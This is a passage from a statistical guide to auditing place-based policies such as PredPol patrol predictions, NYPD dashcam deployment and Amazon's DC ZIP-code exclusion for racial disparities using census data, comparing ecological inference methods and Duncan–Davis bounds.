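Smaller areas match the policy better, but the figures for them are less reliable. The race figures for block groups came from the American Community Survey, which questions a sample of households and pools five years of answers for small areas. Its margins of error can be large. If the true split in Area 1 could differ from 800 and 200 by up to 100 people either way, the town's gap could be anywhere from 13.4 to 18.8 points.

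The Markup and Gizmodo reran their analysis with every population estimate at the bottom of its margin of error, then with every estimate at the top. The results for Black, Latino, Asian and White residents didn't change significantly, but the results for Native Americans did, so the reporters left those out. They used the lowest of the three results throughout, so they write "at least" before many percentages. Moving every estimate in the same direction is a limited test because real errors run high in some areas and low in others. An auditor can estimate the uncertainty better by repeatedly drawing a separate error for each area and recalculating the gap.

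A full census has no sampling error, but the US Census Bureau added random noise to its 2020 counts to protect people's privacy. The noise mostly cancels out over hundreds of areas, but on a single block it can exceed the count of a small group. It can also produce implausible counts, such as a block with children and no adults. An auditor who sees these can combine neighbouring blocks, although that brings back the problem of large areas.

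Population figures also go out of date. At the time of the PredPol audit, the latest block-level counts were more than ten years old, and in most block groups the Black, Latino or White population had changed by 30% or more. The block-level check covered only the 2% of block groups where none of these three populations had changed by more than 20%. Neighbourhoods that change so little in eight years may differ from the rest of a city, so the 66% may not hold elsewhere.

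### People who don't live there

Census figures leave out the shoppers and drivers whom many patrols affect. In ten of the 38 jurisdictions, the reporters did not find the usual pattern by race and income, so they looked more closely at where the boxes were. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many of the boxes were over car parks at shopping centres, sports fields and other commercial sites in wealthier, White neighbourhoods. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many were for drink-driving and traffic offences on major roads. The analysis had attributed all of these boxes to nearby residents, most of whom had little to do with them.

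The reporters describe this check only for the places that departed from the pattern. Commercial boxes could have distorted the figures for other cities as well, in either direction. It is safer to classify every location by land use beforehand, then run the analysis with and without the commercial ones. If the two results differ a lot, the auditor needs mobility data for the commercial locations.

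### Assigning exposure along a route

For deliveries and repairs, only the stops count, since a van that drives past a house delivers nothing to it. The order of the stops can create a disparity even if the crew eventually reaches everyone. Suppose a crew restores power to Area 1 after one hour, Area 2 after four and Area 3 after seven. Group A's average wait is

(800 × 1 + 500 × 4 + 200 × 7) / 1,500 = 2.8 hours,

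and group B's is 5.2 hours.

The areas a patrol drives through also matter, because officers can stop people along the way. The auditor can split the vehicle's path wherever it crosses an area boundary and add up the minutes spent in each area. Suppose a patrol car drives through Area 3 for 30 minutes and then parks in Area 1 for 60 minutes. Counting only the parked time gives an average of 32 minutes for group A and 8 for group B. Adding the drive raises these to 36 and 24, which narrows the gap from 24 minutes to 12. The auditor also has to decide whether a minute spent driving through an area should count as much as a minute parked there, and should do so before seeing either result.

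Census boundaries often run down the middle of a street, so a small GPS error can put a car in the wrong area. To address this, the auditor can draw a band of fixed width around the route and count everyone who lives inside it. But where the band covers only part of an area, the auditor has to assume that both groups are spread evenly across that area, so the result is no longer exact. Trying several widths will show how much the result depends on this assumption.

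### PredPol's patrol recommendations

The PredPol audit used company reports that Gizmodo found on an unsecured server. The reporters kept 5.9 million predictions that 38 US police and sheriff's departments had received between February 2018 and January 2021. They ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of predictions and compared the top and bottom 5% with the jurisdiction as a whole.

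| Jurisdictions, out of 38, where | Black residents | Latino residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's share is above average in the most-targeted block groups | 25 | 21 | 8 |
| The group's share is above average in the least-targeted block groups | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| Most of the group lives in block groups with fewer predictions than the median | 4 | 7 | 20 |

These counts show how widespread the pattern was, but not how large it was. The reporters also correlated the number of predictions in a block group with its racial make-up. The median correlations across jurisdictions were weak, at 0.16 for Black, 0.14 for Latino and −0.26 for White residents.

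The weighting formula would have given the average number of predictions per member of each group from the same data, but these figures don't include it. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders came closer. According to the reporters, it estimated that if Indianapolis had used the software, Latino residents would have experienced 200% to 400% as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 150% to 250% as much.

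PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the reporters' data incomplete and erroneous. He said the files for at least 20 departments included test reports from after the departments had stopped using the software. The reporters had already found and removed predictions outside the dates of use for 20 departments. He also said Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions. One block group there, with 1,810 residents, got 12,187 predictions in nearly two years. The reporters kept these predictions because the police had received them.

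The more serious disagreement is about need. MacDonald argued that the software has no information about residents' race and marks more boxes where people report more crime. In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, a critique of the coverage, the journalist Jesse Singal objects to the claim that the software "perpetuates" bias, a claim he says rests on the larger number of predictions in Blacker and poorer neighbourhoods. The reporters compared the most-targeted areas with each jurisdiction as a whole, and that comparison is solid apart from the errors of scale and census data. It can't establish that PredPol sent more patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods than the crime there warranted. Reported crime can't settle that either, because it partly reflects who calls the police and where officers look.

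The audit also measured recommendations, which officers were free to ignore. The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, recorded responses to less than 2% of predictions, though it may not have recorded every response. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that officers spent under a minute at most predicted locations and more than an hour at some. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 predictions over 29 months for one low-income housing complex. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) quotes the city's deputy police chief calling the software "bias-by-proxy", but he also said that officers spent time at the complex because of other police programmes. Even an exactly measured disparity in recommendations could therefore differ a great deal from the disparity in patrols.

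PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examines 23,760 of its predictions for Plainfield and reports that fewer than 1% succeeded. That weakens any claim that the boxes showed officers where a crime was about to happen. But crimes are rare on any one block during any one shift, so even a well-chosen box would usually miss, and a low success rate alone can't show whether the boxes had more crime than other places. Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took on its engineers.

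### Police cars in New York dashcam images

Auditing actual patrols requires data on where the police went, which New York's police department doesn't publish. Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, looked for police cars in 24.8 million images from ride-hail drivers' dashboard cameras. They compared groups using only the 20.8 million images taken after 4 October 2020, because the earlier ones came mostly from Manhattan and Brooklyn. The later set included at least one image from 99.6% of the city's block groups.

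They trained an image-recognition model to find marked police cars and tested it on 20,000 random images, of which 239 contained one. Given one image with a police car and one without, the model ranks the right one higher 99% of the time. It still makes mistakes, so they corrected the count for each area:

share with a police car = flagged share × P(car | flagged) + unflagged share × P(car | unflagged).

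Suppose the model flags 1% of an area's images, and a police car appears in 80% of the flagged images and 0.4% of the unflagged ones. The corrected share of images showing a police car is then about 1.2%, with 0.8% from flagged images and 0.4% from unflagged ones. The missed cars add a lot because nearly all the images are unflagged. The correction works only if the model is equally reliable everywhere. Franchi and colleagues checked this by comparing areas above and below the median for income and for each racial group's share, and found no significant differences. The model missed more cars near police stations, but adjusting for that barely changed the main results.

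They then weighted each block group by the number of residents from each racial group, using the formula that gives 58% and 42% in the invented town. In residential zones, Black and Hispanic residents faced 1.08 times the city's average police presence, White residents 0.95 times, and Asian residents 0.81 times. The highest figure is about a third above the lowest. Including commercial and manufacturing zones reduced that difference to 19%.

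The choice of zones had an even larger effect on the comparison by income. In residential zones, police presence was lowest in the richest quarter of block groups, at 0.91 times the city average, and highest in the poorest quarter, at 1.19 times. When Franchi and colleagues included all zones, the richest quarter had the highest presence, probably because wealthy commercial districts have many police cars. The residential figures are a better guide to what people experience near home, but they leave out people who live in commercial districts and see the police cars there.

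A police car parked on one corner in New York can't be seen from most of the block group, so patrols are not strictly place-based at this scale. Franchi and colleagues had to assume that all residents of a block group were equally likely to see a police car. They chose small areas to make this more plausible, but they acknowledge that exposure may still vary by race within them. Their images also exclude officers on foot and unmarked cars, and drivers may have avoided or been unable to enter streets with protests, where there were probably more police.

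The researchers did not adjust for crime, so their analysis cannot show whether the deployment was justified. They argue that unequal police presence matters whatever its cause, partly because it affects who gets arrested and so distorts the data that other algorithms learn from. Franchi points out in Gothamist's *NYPD does not report where it deploys police* that the department could make the image search unnecessary by releasing its deployment data. Those records would remove detection and sampling errors, but an auditor would still need census figures to compare groups.

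### Amazon's excluded ZIP codes

In June 2022, Amazon stopped using its own delivery fleet in two Washington, D.C., ZIP codes. The rule was strictly place-based, applying to every address in them, so an auditor could calculate the racial disparity in exclusion exactly from the racial composition of Prime subscribers in each ZIP code. The census, however, covers all residents, so its figures will give a somewhat different answer if subscription rates differ by race within a ZIP code.

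Delivery speed varied within the two excluded ZIP codes. According to the DC Office of the Attorney General, more than 72% of Prime packages there arrived within two days in 2021, before the exclusion. In 2023 the figure was 25% in one ZIP code and 24% in the other, while the rate across the District had risen to more than 74%. These totals can't show whether Black and White subscribers in the same ZIP code got equally fast delivery.

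Deliveries slowed sharply in the two ZIP codes after a specific decision, while they became faster in the city as a whole. This is good evidence that the decision caused the slowdown. The areas are low-income as well as predominantly Black (Hadero, 2024, *Lawsuit*), so the location data can't show whether Amazon chose them because of race, income or drivers' safety.

Amazon settled the case for $8.25 million. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reprints the attorney general's announcement of 1 October 2026, and *Amazon to pay $8.25M to settle DC lawsuit over Prime deliveries* (Rajaee, 2026) also reports the sum. Of this, $7.25 million will refund nearly half of the membership fees that affected residents paid during the exclusion, and $1 million is a penalty. Amazon had ended the exclusion in April 2026. The settlement also includes safeguards to let customers make informed decisions about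 membership if Amazon excludes areas again. The suit never alleged racial discrimination, so its outcome is little guide to how a court would treat a disparity calculated from ZIP codes.

### Data centres

The location of data centres can also be audited against a census, but deciding who is exposed takes more care. The Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI*, published at George Washington University on 19 November 2026, examines whether US data centres are more likely to be in neighbourhoods with higher concentrations of people of color, and who bears the burdens and receives the benefits. Each block group either contains a data centre or doesn't, so the disparity in who lives in a block group with one is identified. But noise can cross a block-group boundary, and tax revenue may go to a whole county. An auditor would need separate maps of who is exposed to the noise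 and who benefits from the revenue, and the two maps could show opposite disparities.

To find out who lived near a site when a company chose it, the auditor needs census figures from before the decision. Residents may move away once construction starts, so later figures would reflect both the company's choice of neighbourhood and the residents' response to it.

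## Single-number estimates from area data and their errors

The service in the invented town reaches only some residents of each area, so the census and the log are no longer enough to determine the gap between the groups. An auditor who wants a single number has to assume values for the missing cells. Three methods are common, and with the town's figures they give gaps of 40, 16 and 67 percentage points, all with group B behind.

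### Three methods and three answers

The crudest method labels everyone in an area as a member of its majority group. Area 1 is 80% group A, so the auditor counts all 1,000 residents as group A. The auditor counts everyone in Area 3 as group B and leaves out Area 2, which has no majority. The service reached 70% of the people labelled A and 30% of the people labelled B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor can require a larger majority before applying a label, but this leaves out more areas.

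The neighbourhood estimate, also called the weighted estimator, assumes that people in the same area have the same rate whatever their group. The auditor assigns each area's overall rate to both groups, then averages these rates for each group according to where its members live. The calculation is the same as for the patrol and gives the same result, 58% for group A and 42% for group B, a gap of 16 points. For this service, though, the result depends on that assumption. *Ecological regression and voting rights* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1990) proposed the method as an alternative to ecological regression, which the plaintiffs had used in a voting-rights case.

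Ecological regression assumes that each group's rate is the same in every area, apart from random variation. The auditor plots the share reached in each area against group A's share of the population, fits a straight line and extends it to where group A's share is 0% and 100%. In the town, the share reached rises from 30% to 70% as group A's share rises from 20% to 80%. The extended line gives 83% where everyone belongs to group A and 17% where nobody does, a gap of 67 points. If the areas differ in population, the auditor gives the larger ones more weight when fitting the line.

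In Area 1, the neighbourhood estimate implies that the service reached 560 members of group A and 140 of group B, while ecological regression implies 667 and 33. Both pairs add up to the log's total of 700. An auditor who uses the neighbourhood estimate attributes the whole difference among areas to place, while one who uses ecological regression attributes it all to group membership. Majority labelling counts Area 1's 200 members of group B as group A, so it compares two places rather than two groups.

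### The exact errors

Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, give exact formulas for how far the neighbourhood estimate and ecological regression miss the true gap, leaving aside chance variation in the sample. In the town's terms, the symbols are:

- Y is 1 for a person whom the service reached and 0 for anyone else.
- X is 1 for a member of group A and 0 for a member of group B.
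- N is the area where the person lives, and X_N is group A's share of that area's population.
- D is the true gap, the share of group A reached minus the share of group B reached.
- E is an average over all residents, Var is a variance, and Cov is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A vertical bar means "among people with the same".

The errors are then

neighbourhood estimate − D = −E[Cov(Y, X | N)] / Var(X),

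ecological regression − D = E[Cov(Y, X_N | X)] / Var(X_N).

The covariance in the first formula measures the gap between groups within the same area. If group A makes up a share *x* of an area and its rate there is *d* higher than group B's, the covariance is *x*(1 − *x*)*d*. Evenly split areas therefore get the most weight, and areas with only one group get none. The neighbourhood estimate is right only if the weighted average of these gaps is zero, either because the two groups have the same rate in every mixed area or because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

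The covariance in the second formula compares members of the same group who live in different areas. It is positive if people tend to fare better where group A's share is larger, whichever group they belong to. Ecological regression is right only if this average contextual effect is zero.

The table shows four of the many towns that would produce the same census and service log. In each town, the gap between neighbours is the same in all three areas. The last three columns give each method's estimate minus the true gap, in percentage points.

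| How neighbours fare | Group A reached | Group B reached | True gap | Error of majority labelling | Error of neighbourhood estimate | Error of ecological regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 58.0% | 42.0% | 16.0 | +24 | 0 | +51 |
| A ahead by 20 points | 65.6% | 34.4% | 31.2 | +9 | −15 | +35 |
| A ahead by 67 points | 83.3% | 16.7% | 66.7 | −27 | −51 | 0 |
| B ahead by 20 points | 50.4% | 49.6% | 0.8 | +39 | +15 | +66 |

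The second row illustrates the first formula. In the three areas, *x*(1 − *x*) is 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, an average of 0.19. Multiplying this by the gap of 0.20 gives 0.038, and dividing by Var(X), which is 0.25 when the groups are the same size, gives 0.152. The neighbourhood estimate is therefore about 15 percentage points too low. In the last row, all three methods put group B well behind, although the service reached almost equal shares of the two groups.

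Majority labelling has a less tidy error, which Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, work out. For one group's rate, their formula simplifies to

error = *w* × Δ₁ − *m* × Δ₂.

Here *w* is the share of people with the group's label who aren't members of the group, and *m* is the share of members who don't have the label. Δ₁ is the rate among non-members with the label minus the rate among members with the label. Δ₂ is the rate among members without the label minus the rate among members with the label.

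Suppose the service reaches both groups at the same rate within each area. Mislabelling the 200 members of group B in Area 1 then causes no error, because Δ₁ is zero. But the label also misses 700 of group A's 1,500 members, who live in Areas 2 and 3, where the service reached only 44% of them. Leaving them out raises the estimate of group A's rate to 70%, when the true rate is 58%. Similarly, leaving out members of group B who live in better-served areas lowers the estimate of their group's rate from 42% to 30%. In general, the error depends on both within-area gaps and contextual effects, so the method can give the right answer by chance when the two cancel.

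### Why mixed areas shrink the neighbourhood estimate

Elzayn and colleagues also show that the neighbourhood estimate is always a fixed fraction of the regression slope:

neighbourhood estimate = ecological regression × Var(X_N) / Var(X).

The fraction is the share of the variation in group membership that lies between areas. It is 1 if every area contains only one group and 0 if every area has the same mix. In the town it is 0.06 / 0.25 = 0.24, and 24% of 67 points is 16 points.

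The two methods therefore can't both be right unless the true gap is zero or the areas are completely segregated. They always agree about which group is behind, because one estimate is a positive multiple of the other, so an auditor who runs both learns nothing from that agreement.

The two estimates differ more when the areas are more mixed. Elzayn and colleagues compared COVID-19 vaccination with the 2020 Republican vote in 3,115 US counties, most of which have many voters from both parties. Republican voters' estimated vaccination rate was 5.5 points lower than other voters' under the neighbourhood estimate and 47.9 points lower under ecological regression.

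Differences between the sexes are even harder to estimate this way because women make up about half of nearly every area, so census areas are close to useless for auditing a person-based policy by sex. If women's share had a standard deviation of 2 points across areas, the fraction would be 0.0016, and a regression slope of 50 points would correspond to a neighbourhood estimate of less than a tenth of a point. The slope would also be very unreliable, because the line would have to extend from a narrow cluster of areas near 50% to 0% and 100%. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that estimates of the gender gap in elections tend to be unstable for this reason.

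For an allocation policy, the assumption behind ecological regression is usually harder to defend than the one behind the neighbourhood estimate. Agencies often decide by place, so a resident's chance of getting the service depends on the area as well as on anything about the resident. The patrol in the same town had a true gap of exactly 16 points, but ecological regression would have given 67. The neighbourhood estimate goes wrong when staff choose among neighbours, as officers do when they decide whom to stop. An auditor can at least reason about the direction of that error, because the estimate understates group B's disadvantage if its members fare worse than their neighbours and overstates it if they fare better.

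Whether neighbours from different groups fare alike also depends on the size of the area. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that if the groups fare alike within each voting precinct, they generally won't within each county, because the groups live in different precincts. An auditor who relies on the neighbourhood estimate therefore has to justify the assumption that groups fare alike for the particular areas used, which is usually easier when the areas are small.

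### Checks against known answers

Researchers have sometimes tested these methods on data where they knew the true rates. Freedman and colleagues did so in connection with a 1989 trial over the districts for Los Angeles County's board of supervisors. The plaintiffs used ecological regression to argue that Hispanic and other residents voted as opposing blocs. Nobody could check that directly because the ballot is secret, but party registration was public. Freedman and colleagues ran both methods on precinct registration figures, using the percentage of registered voters who were Hispanic.

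Of the Hispanic voters, 66.8% were registered Democrats, compared with 53.5% of the others. Ecological regression gave 80.5% and 50.1%, and the neighbourhood estimate gave 61.0% and 54.5%. As the formulas predict, the regression overstated the gap because both groups were more likely to register as Democrats in heavily Hispanic precincts. The neighbourhood estimate understated it because Hispanic voters were more likely than their neighbours to be Democrats. Freedman and colleagues were consultants to the county, whose defence benefited from low estimates of polarization, but the registration check uses public figures.

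Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995), in *Bias in Ecological Regression*, add three more cases. The table gives each gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | True gap | Neighbourhood estimate | Ecological regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic registration, Hispanic minus other voters, Los Angeles County | 13 | 7 | 30 |
| Illiteracy, Black minus other residents, US states, 1930 | 14 | 4 | 25 |
| Illiteracy, foreign-born White minus other residents, US states, 1930 | 6 | −1 | −17 |
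| Turnout, Black minus White voters, Lee County, South Carolina, 1982 | −10 | 0 | −3 |

An auditor can't safely use the two estimates as the ends of a range without a further assumption. The truth lies between them in the first two rows but outside them in the other two. Illiteracy was lower in states with more immigrants, although immigrants themselves were more often illiterate, so both methods gave the wrong direction. In Lee County, both estimates were too close to zero.

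Ecological regression can also give impossible answers. It has produced estimates of −10% for illiteracy among foreign-born White residents and 231% for Hispanic support for one California candidate. Such results warn that the assumption may have failed. The neighbourhood estimate can be just as wrong, but it never gives an impossible result because it averages rates that areas actually had. The regression rates of 83% and 17% in the invented town are also possible values, so they would give no warning either.

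An auditor who publishes only the minority's rate is publishing the less reliable of the regression's two estimates. Ansolabehere and Rivers prove that the errors for the two groups are always in opposite directions and that the minority's is larger. If the minority is 20% of the population and its estimated rate is 8 points too high, the majority's is 2 points too low.

### Seventeen million mortgage applications

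Chen and colleagues tested majority labelling and the neighbourhood estimate on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Applicants had reported their race, so the researchers could calculate the true racial gaps in approval. They then estimated the gaps using only the racial composition of the adult population in each applicant's census tract. For majority labelling, they assigned an applicant to a group only if that group's share of the tract exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9.

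Majority labelling overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. It estimated the White rate fairly accurately but put the Black and Hispanic rates too low. As the labelling threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement tended to grow. The neighbourhood estimate understated the same gaps.

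A high threshold removes Black applicants from the comparison unless they live in tracts where nearly everyone is Black. Chen and colleagues found that lenders approved the remaining Black applicants less often than those elsewhere. In the formula, *m* is large and Δ₂ is positive, so the estimated Black approval rate is too low. Most people also lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. This gap made the neighbourhood estimate too low. It also offset part of the error in majority labelling, because the Black label included some White applicants with higher approval rates.

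Chen and colleagues warn against treating 0.5 as the best threshold. It gave the smallest error only because two larger errors happened to offset each other, and an auditor without the true labels can't tell at which threshold that happens. The results were different for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants. Majority labelling overstated or understated their gap with White applicants depending on the threshold, and the neighbourhood estimate was only slightly too low. These applicants tended to live in more mixed areas and differed less from White applicants in income and other measures of economic status.

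The tract figures in the test describe all adults, but mortgage applicants may have a different racial mix from their neighbours. Some of the measured error could come from that mismatch, which the formulas leave out. The same limitation applies to many audits.

Whether weighting understates or overstates the disparity depends on the sign of the correlation between the outcome and the part of race that the proxy fails to predict. Later papers sometimes state the findings too broadly. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) summarises them as showing that weighting understates the disparity whenever the two are correlated. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that the estimate must understate the disparity if Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than White applicants.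 That is true when comparing neighbours, but not when comparing all Black and all White applicants.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two neighbourhoods. In the richer one, it approves 70% of the 70 advantaged-group applicants and 80% of the 30 disadvantaged-group applicants. In the poorer one, it approves 20% of the 30 advantaged-group applicants and 30% of the 70 disadvantaged-group applicants. The disadvantaged group has the higher approval rate in each neighbourhood, but its overall rate is 10 points lower because most of its applicants live in the poorer one. Majority labelling overstates this gap as 46 points, and the neighbourhood estimate overstates it as 18.

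Auditors sometimes use majority labels in a further regression that controls for need or income, but the controls don't correct errors in the labels. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the resulting coefficients are weighted mixtures of the true ones, so the coefficient reported for one group partly measures how other groups are treated.

### Adjusting for other differences between areas

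Ecological regression fails when a group's rate varies with area composition. Sometimes the auditor knows why it varies. Suppose another town has four areas of 1,000 people, and its repair crews work from a depot near two of them.

| | Group A's share | Near the depot | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 80% | Yes | 76% |
| Area 2 | 60% | Yes | 72% |
| Area 3 | 40% | No | 38% |
| Area 4 | 20% | No | 34% |

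The true rates behind these figures are 80% for group A and 60% for group B near the depot, and 50% for group A and 30% for group B elsewhere. The true gap across the town is 32 points. The gap within each area accounts for 20 of these, and the other 12 arise because more of group A lives near the depot. Plain ecological regression puts the town-wide gap at 80 points, and the neighbourhood estimate puts it at 16.

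Kuriwaki and McCartan set out a procedure for using such information, which statisticians call a covariate:

1. Fit a regression of area outcomes on area composition, letting each group's rate depend on the covariate. In the example, this means one line for the two areas near the depot and another for the two areas farther away.
2. Use the fitted regression to predict the outcome in each area if everyone there belonged to group A and the covariate stayed the same. The predictions are 80% near the depot and 50% elsewhere.
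3. Average the predictions, weighting each area by the number of group A members who live there. Of the 2,000 members, 1,400 live near the depot, so the average is 71%.
4. Do the same for group B, which gives 39%, and subtract.

The result is 32 points, which is the true gap. Both fitted lines have a slope of only 20 points because the slope measures only the gap between neighbours. The third step adds the part of the disparity that comes from where each group lives. An auditor who stopped at the slope would be controlling for location, which could hide discrimination just as controlling for neighbourhood could in a study of redlining.

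The procedure assumes coarsening at random, which means that among areas with the same covariates, each group's average rate doesn't depend on the area's composition or population. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, show how strong this assumption is without covariates. In a study of air pollution, it would mean that low-income residents of Los Angeles and of rural Montana breathe equally polluted air on average. Covariates make the assumption easier to believe, but the auditor can't confirm it from area totals. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a statistical test of it, which they say has limited power.

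Composition must also vary among areas with the same covariates. If both areas near the depot were 80% group A, the auditor could not fit a line there. In Kuriwaki and McCartan's example from the 1968 election, counties with a similar history of slavery would make a better comparison, but the share of people enslaved in 1860 predicts the Black share of the population so closely that the regression would become very unstable. Adding covariates makes the condition more plausible but leaves less information for the estimate.

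A few unusual areas can also largely determine the fitted line. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts, most with a small share of one group. The group's true rate was 51%, and ecological regression recovered it almost exactly. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90% of residents and all of its members had the outcome. The true rate rose only to 53%, but the estimate was more than 40 points too high. Adding a covariate that set this precinct apart brought the estimate back to 51%. An auditor can look for such areas by refitting the line with each area left out in turn.

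### Tests of the adjusted estimates

North Carolina's public voter file lists each voter's race and party registration, so Kuriwaki and McCartan could use it to test four methods against the true figures. They combined 5.1 million records into totals for 2,465 precincts and tried to estimate from these the percentage of each racial group registered as Democrats.

The first method was plain ecological regression. The second was Gary King's 1997 model, which makes the same basic assumption but keeps every area's rates between 0% and 100%. The third, a model by Rosen and colleagues, uses counts of people instead of percentages. The fourth was McCartan and Kuriwaki's own method, which adjusts for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university. It allows these covariates to have flexible, nonlinear effects, then corrects for the errors this flexibility introduces.

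| | White voters | Black voters | Hispanic voters | Black–White gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19.5% | 73.8% | 33.2% | 54 points |
| Ecological regression | 17.5% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 67 points |
| King's model | 13.8% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 72 points |
| Rosen and colleagues' model | 17.8% | 83.3% | 12.3% | 66 points |
| Regression with covariates | 17.6% | 84.2% | 28.7% | 67 points |

Every method overstated the gap between Black and White voters. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the regression line. The covariates greatly reduced the error for Hispanic voters, for whom the other methods missed by 20 points or more. For the Black–White gap, they reduced the error by about 5 points compared with King's model, but by less than one point compared with plain ecological regression.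 Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that the covariates helped less here because racial composition varies too little among equally urban precincts.

The count model was also sensitive to how Libertarians, who are 0.6% of voters, were categorized. The figures above group them with the unaffiliated. When Kuriwaki and McCartan made Libertarians a separate category, the estimate for Black Democrats fell from 83% to 42%.

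A second test used anonymous ballot records from 2020, which show how each voter chose in several contests. The aim was to estimate how many people in 63 congressional districts split their ticket between parties for president and the House of Representatives. The methods tended to find too few ticket splitters, which again made Biden and Trump voters look more different than they were. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican House candidate, but the regression line gave 9%, and it gave 102% for Trump voters. Covariates improved the estimates only modestly, perhaps because they described whole counties while the votes came from precincts.

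These tests used voting data, and people tend to be most partisan when they are among their own side. For a city service, contextual effects could run in the other direction, and ecological regression would then understate the gap. The tests still show that an error of 10 points or more may remain after adding sensible covariates, even with millions of records.

An auditor usually has no true answer to compare with, so McCartan and Kuriwaki calculate how much damage a missing covariate could do. The error it causes is at most

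ρ × S × C_Y × C_X.

S is a scale that the auditor can estimate from the data, and ρ is a correlation that can't exceed 1. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in outcomes the missing covariate would explain, and C_X increases with how well it would predict area composition. The auditor doesn't know C_Y or C_X, but can gauge plausible values by leaving out each known covariate in turn.

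In North Carolina, leaving out any one covariate implied an error of less than 10 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan could think of no missing factor strong enough to erase a gap of more than 50 points, so they remained confident that registration differs by race. They were right about the direction of the gap, but the adjusted estimate was about 12 points too high, a larger error than any of these comparisons had suggested.

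## Ranges that hold under weaker assumptions

The three single numbers for the invented town, 40, 16 and 67 points, each depend on an assumption that the census and the log can't confirm. The auditor can instead report bounds, the lowest and highest disparity that fit the data and the stated assumptions. If the auditor assumes nothing about how neighbours fare, the bounds for this town are too far apart to show which group is behind. Assuming the direction of an effect, but not its size, can bring them much closer together.

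### Bounds with no assumption about neighbours

The totals for Area 3 limit what the missing cells can be. The service reached 300 people there, but only 200 members of group A live in the area, so at least 100 of the people reached, and at most all 300, belong to group B. The table applies the same reasoning to each area. This is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality, expressed in numbers of people.

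| | Group B residents | People reached | Fewest members of B reached | Most members of B reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 200 | 700 | 0 | 200 |
| Area 2 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Area 3 | 800 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Town | 1,500 | 1,500 | 100 | 1,000 |

Everyone else the service reached belongs to group A. If it reached 100 members of group B, it reached 1,400 members of group A, so the rates are 7% for group B and 93% for group A. If it reached 1,000 members of group B, the rates are 67% and 33%. The gap, group B's rate minus group A's, is therefore between −87 and +33 percentage points, where a negative number means group B is behind. Statisticians call these limits the Duncan–Davis bounds, after the two researchers who published the idea in 1953.

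Nobody can narrow this range without more data or an assumption, because every gap inside it fits the totals. The neighbourhood estimate, here −16, always lies inside the range because the totals never rule out that neighbours fare alike. The ecological regression estimate, −67, also lies inside it in this town but may fall outside it in others.

Elzayn and colleagues give a formula for the width of the range. If *x* is group B's share of an area and *y* is the share of residents reached, then

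width = average of min(*x*, 1 − *x*, *y*, 1 − *y*) / Var(X),

where the average is over residents and Var(X) is 0.25 for two groups of equal size. The smallest of the four shares is 0.2 in Area 1, 0.5 in Area 2 and 0.2 in Area 3. Their average is 0.3, and dividing by 0.25 gives a width of 120 points. More than half of this comes from Area 2, where the groups and the outcomes are both evenly split.

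Smaller areas can therefore narrow the range without any new assumption. Suppose Area 2 consists of two districts of 500 people each, one 90% group A and the other 90% group B, and the service reached half the people in each. Using the districts instead of the whole area would narrow the town's range to between −60 and +7 points. If segregation is strong enough, the bounds can also show which group was reached at a higher rate. Suppose another town has two areas of 1,000 people each, and the service reached 900 people in one, which is 95% group A, and 100 in the other, which is 95% group B. The gap must then lie between −90 and −70 points.

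The range is also narrow when the policy reaches very few people, but a narrow range is less useful in that case. If officers stop 2% of the residents of each area in the invented town, each group's rate lies between 0% and 4%, and the gap can't exceed 4 points in either direction. But one group's rate could be many times the other's, so the auditor can't apply a ratio test such as the four-fifths rule.

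Even these bounds assume that the census describes the people the policy could have reached. People stopped on the street in a shopping district may live elsewhere, so the true gap there could lie outside the bounds.

### Other proxies, more groups and error rates

Kallus and colleagues extend the calculation from areas to any proxy, such as a county combined with an income. Among people with the same proxy value, let *p* be the share whom the policy reached and *q* the share who belong to a given group. Then the group's share of the people reached lies between

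max(0, 1 − (1 − *q*)/*p*) and min(1, *q*/*p*).

In Area 3, *p* is 0.3 and group B's *q* is 0.8, so group B makes up between a third and all of the 300 people reached. To find a group's lowest and highest possible rates, the auditor multiplies each limit by the number of people reached, adds up the results over all proxy values and divides by the size of the group. The lower bound on the gap is group B's lowest rate minus group A's highest, and the upper bound is group B's highest rate minus group A's lowest.

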